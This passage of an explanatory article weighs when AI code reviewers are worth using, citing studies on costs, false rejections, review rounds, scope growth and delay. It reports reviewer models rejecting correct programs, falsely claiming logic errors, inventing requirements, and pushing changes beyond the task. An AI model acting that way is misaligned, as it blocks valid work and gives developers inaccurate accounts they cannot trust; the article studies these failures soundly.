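If a missed gap in the refund feature costs 500 euros in complaints and staff time, even the reviewer that overlooks 79 percent of gaps saves the shop 190 euros per feature. For a feature that only changes a page's colours, where a mistake costs 5 euros, the best reviewer in the table loses the shop 13 euros. The cost of a mistake therefore matters more than the choice of reviewer, unless the reviewer catches almost nothing.

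A second reviewer's value also depends on the tests. If an end-to-end test already reads the provider's records, the refund stub can't reach customers, so the shop gains little from a reviewer also finding it. The reviewer is then useful mainly for requirements the tests don't cover.

### Invented faults

Critics of AI review say that a model told to find faults will invent them. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five older models whether short programs met their requirements, without letting the models run any code. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 73 percent when it also had to explain and fix the faults. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 26 to 36 percent. In nearly half of the false rejections, the models wrongly reported a logic error, and in 14 percent they made up a requirement.

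Some instructions probably encourage this. According to the documentation for BMad, a set of workflows for coding agents, a review with no findings stops the process until the reviewer looks again or explains why it found nothing.

Developers also reject many findings in practice. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3 percent of the 31,073 comments they responded to from the review tool CodeRabbit. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) points out that this is not the rate of false alarms, because developers also rejected comments that were redundant or outside the scope of the change.

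The rate of false alarms may depend on how the review is set up. Shen and colleagues tested reviewers that could run code and were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional fault. These reviewers rejected 6 to 20 percent of the correct patches. Jin and Chen propose testing the reviewer's suggested fix alongside the original code. If the original already passes every test, the developer has reason to doubt the reviewer's finding.

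### Endless rounds

A builder and a reviewer can keep finding things to change, as the 51 extra reviews in Abdo and Brom's projects show, but later rounds seem to add little. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent between the first and second rounds of debate and then stayed flat through the fifth. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time, no verdict changed, so asking the same reviewer to recheck unchanged code is unlikely to help.

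A fixed limit, such as the three rounds in freeCodeCamp's tutorial, solves most of this problem. Qiu and Gill's rule of accepting work that passes the first review also helps.

### Needless complexity

Review can make a change larger than it needs to be. In one of Qiu and Gill's repair tasks, the agent had to add an option to part of Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Without review, it wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In the other run, a reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The builder then added a new function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed.

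But review can also simplify a change. In a repair to Matplotlib, which draws charts, the unreviewed agent restored settings after the program had erased them. The critic noticed that the program should not have erased them. The reviewed patch had about 20 lines instead of 45, and only the reviewed version passed.

The new rules requiring evidence did not address scope, and Qiu and Gill suggest a critic that checks it. In the shop, the reviewer could be required to tie each finding to a line of the specification. To add refunds in several currencies, it would have to ask the owner to change the specification before the builder wrote any code.

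### Delay without improvement

Some reviews only slow the work down. When Claude reviewed its own programs in a study by Xiang and colleagues, it solved no more problems, but each problem cost 72 percent more and took 50 seconds longer. Human review is already a bottleneck in many firms, and comments that developers reject make it worse.

The AI review is usually quick. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a medium-effort review by Opus typically took about 40 seconds, and during an overnight run nobody is waiting for it. Sorting through the findings in the morning takes people longer. A developer can limit that time by using review only where a mistake would have serious consequences, and by recording how many findings lead to a real repair.
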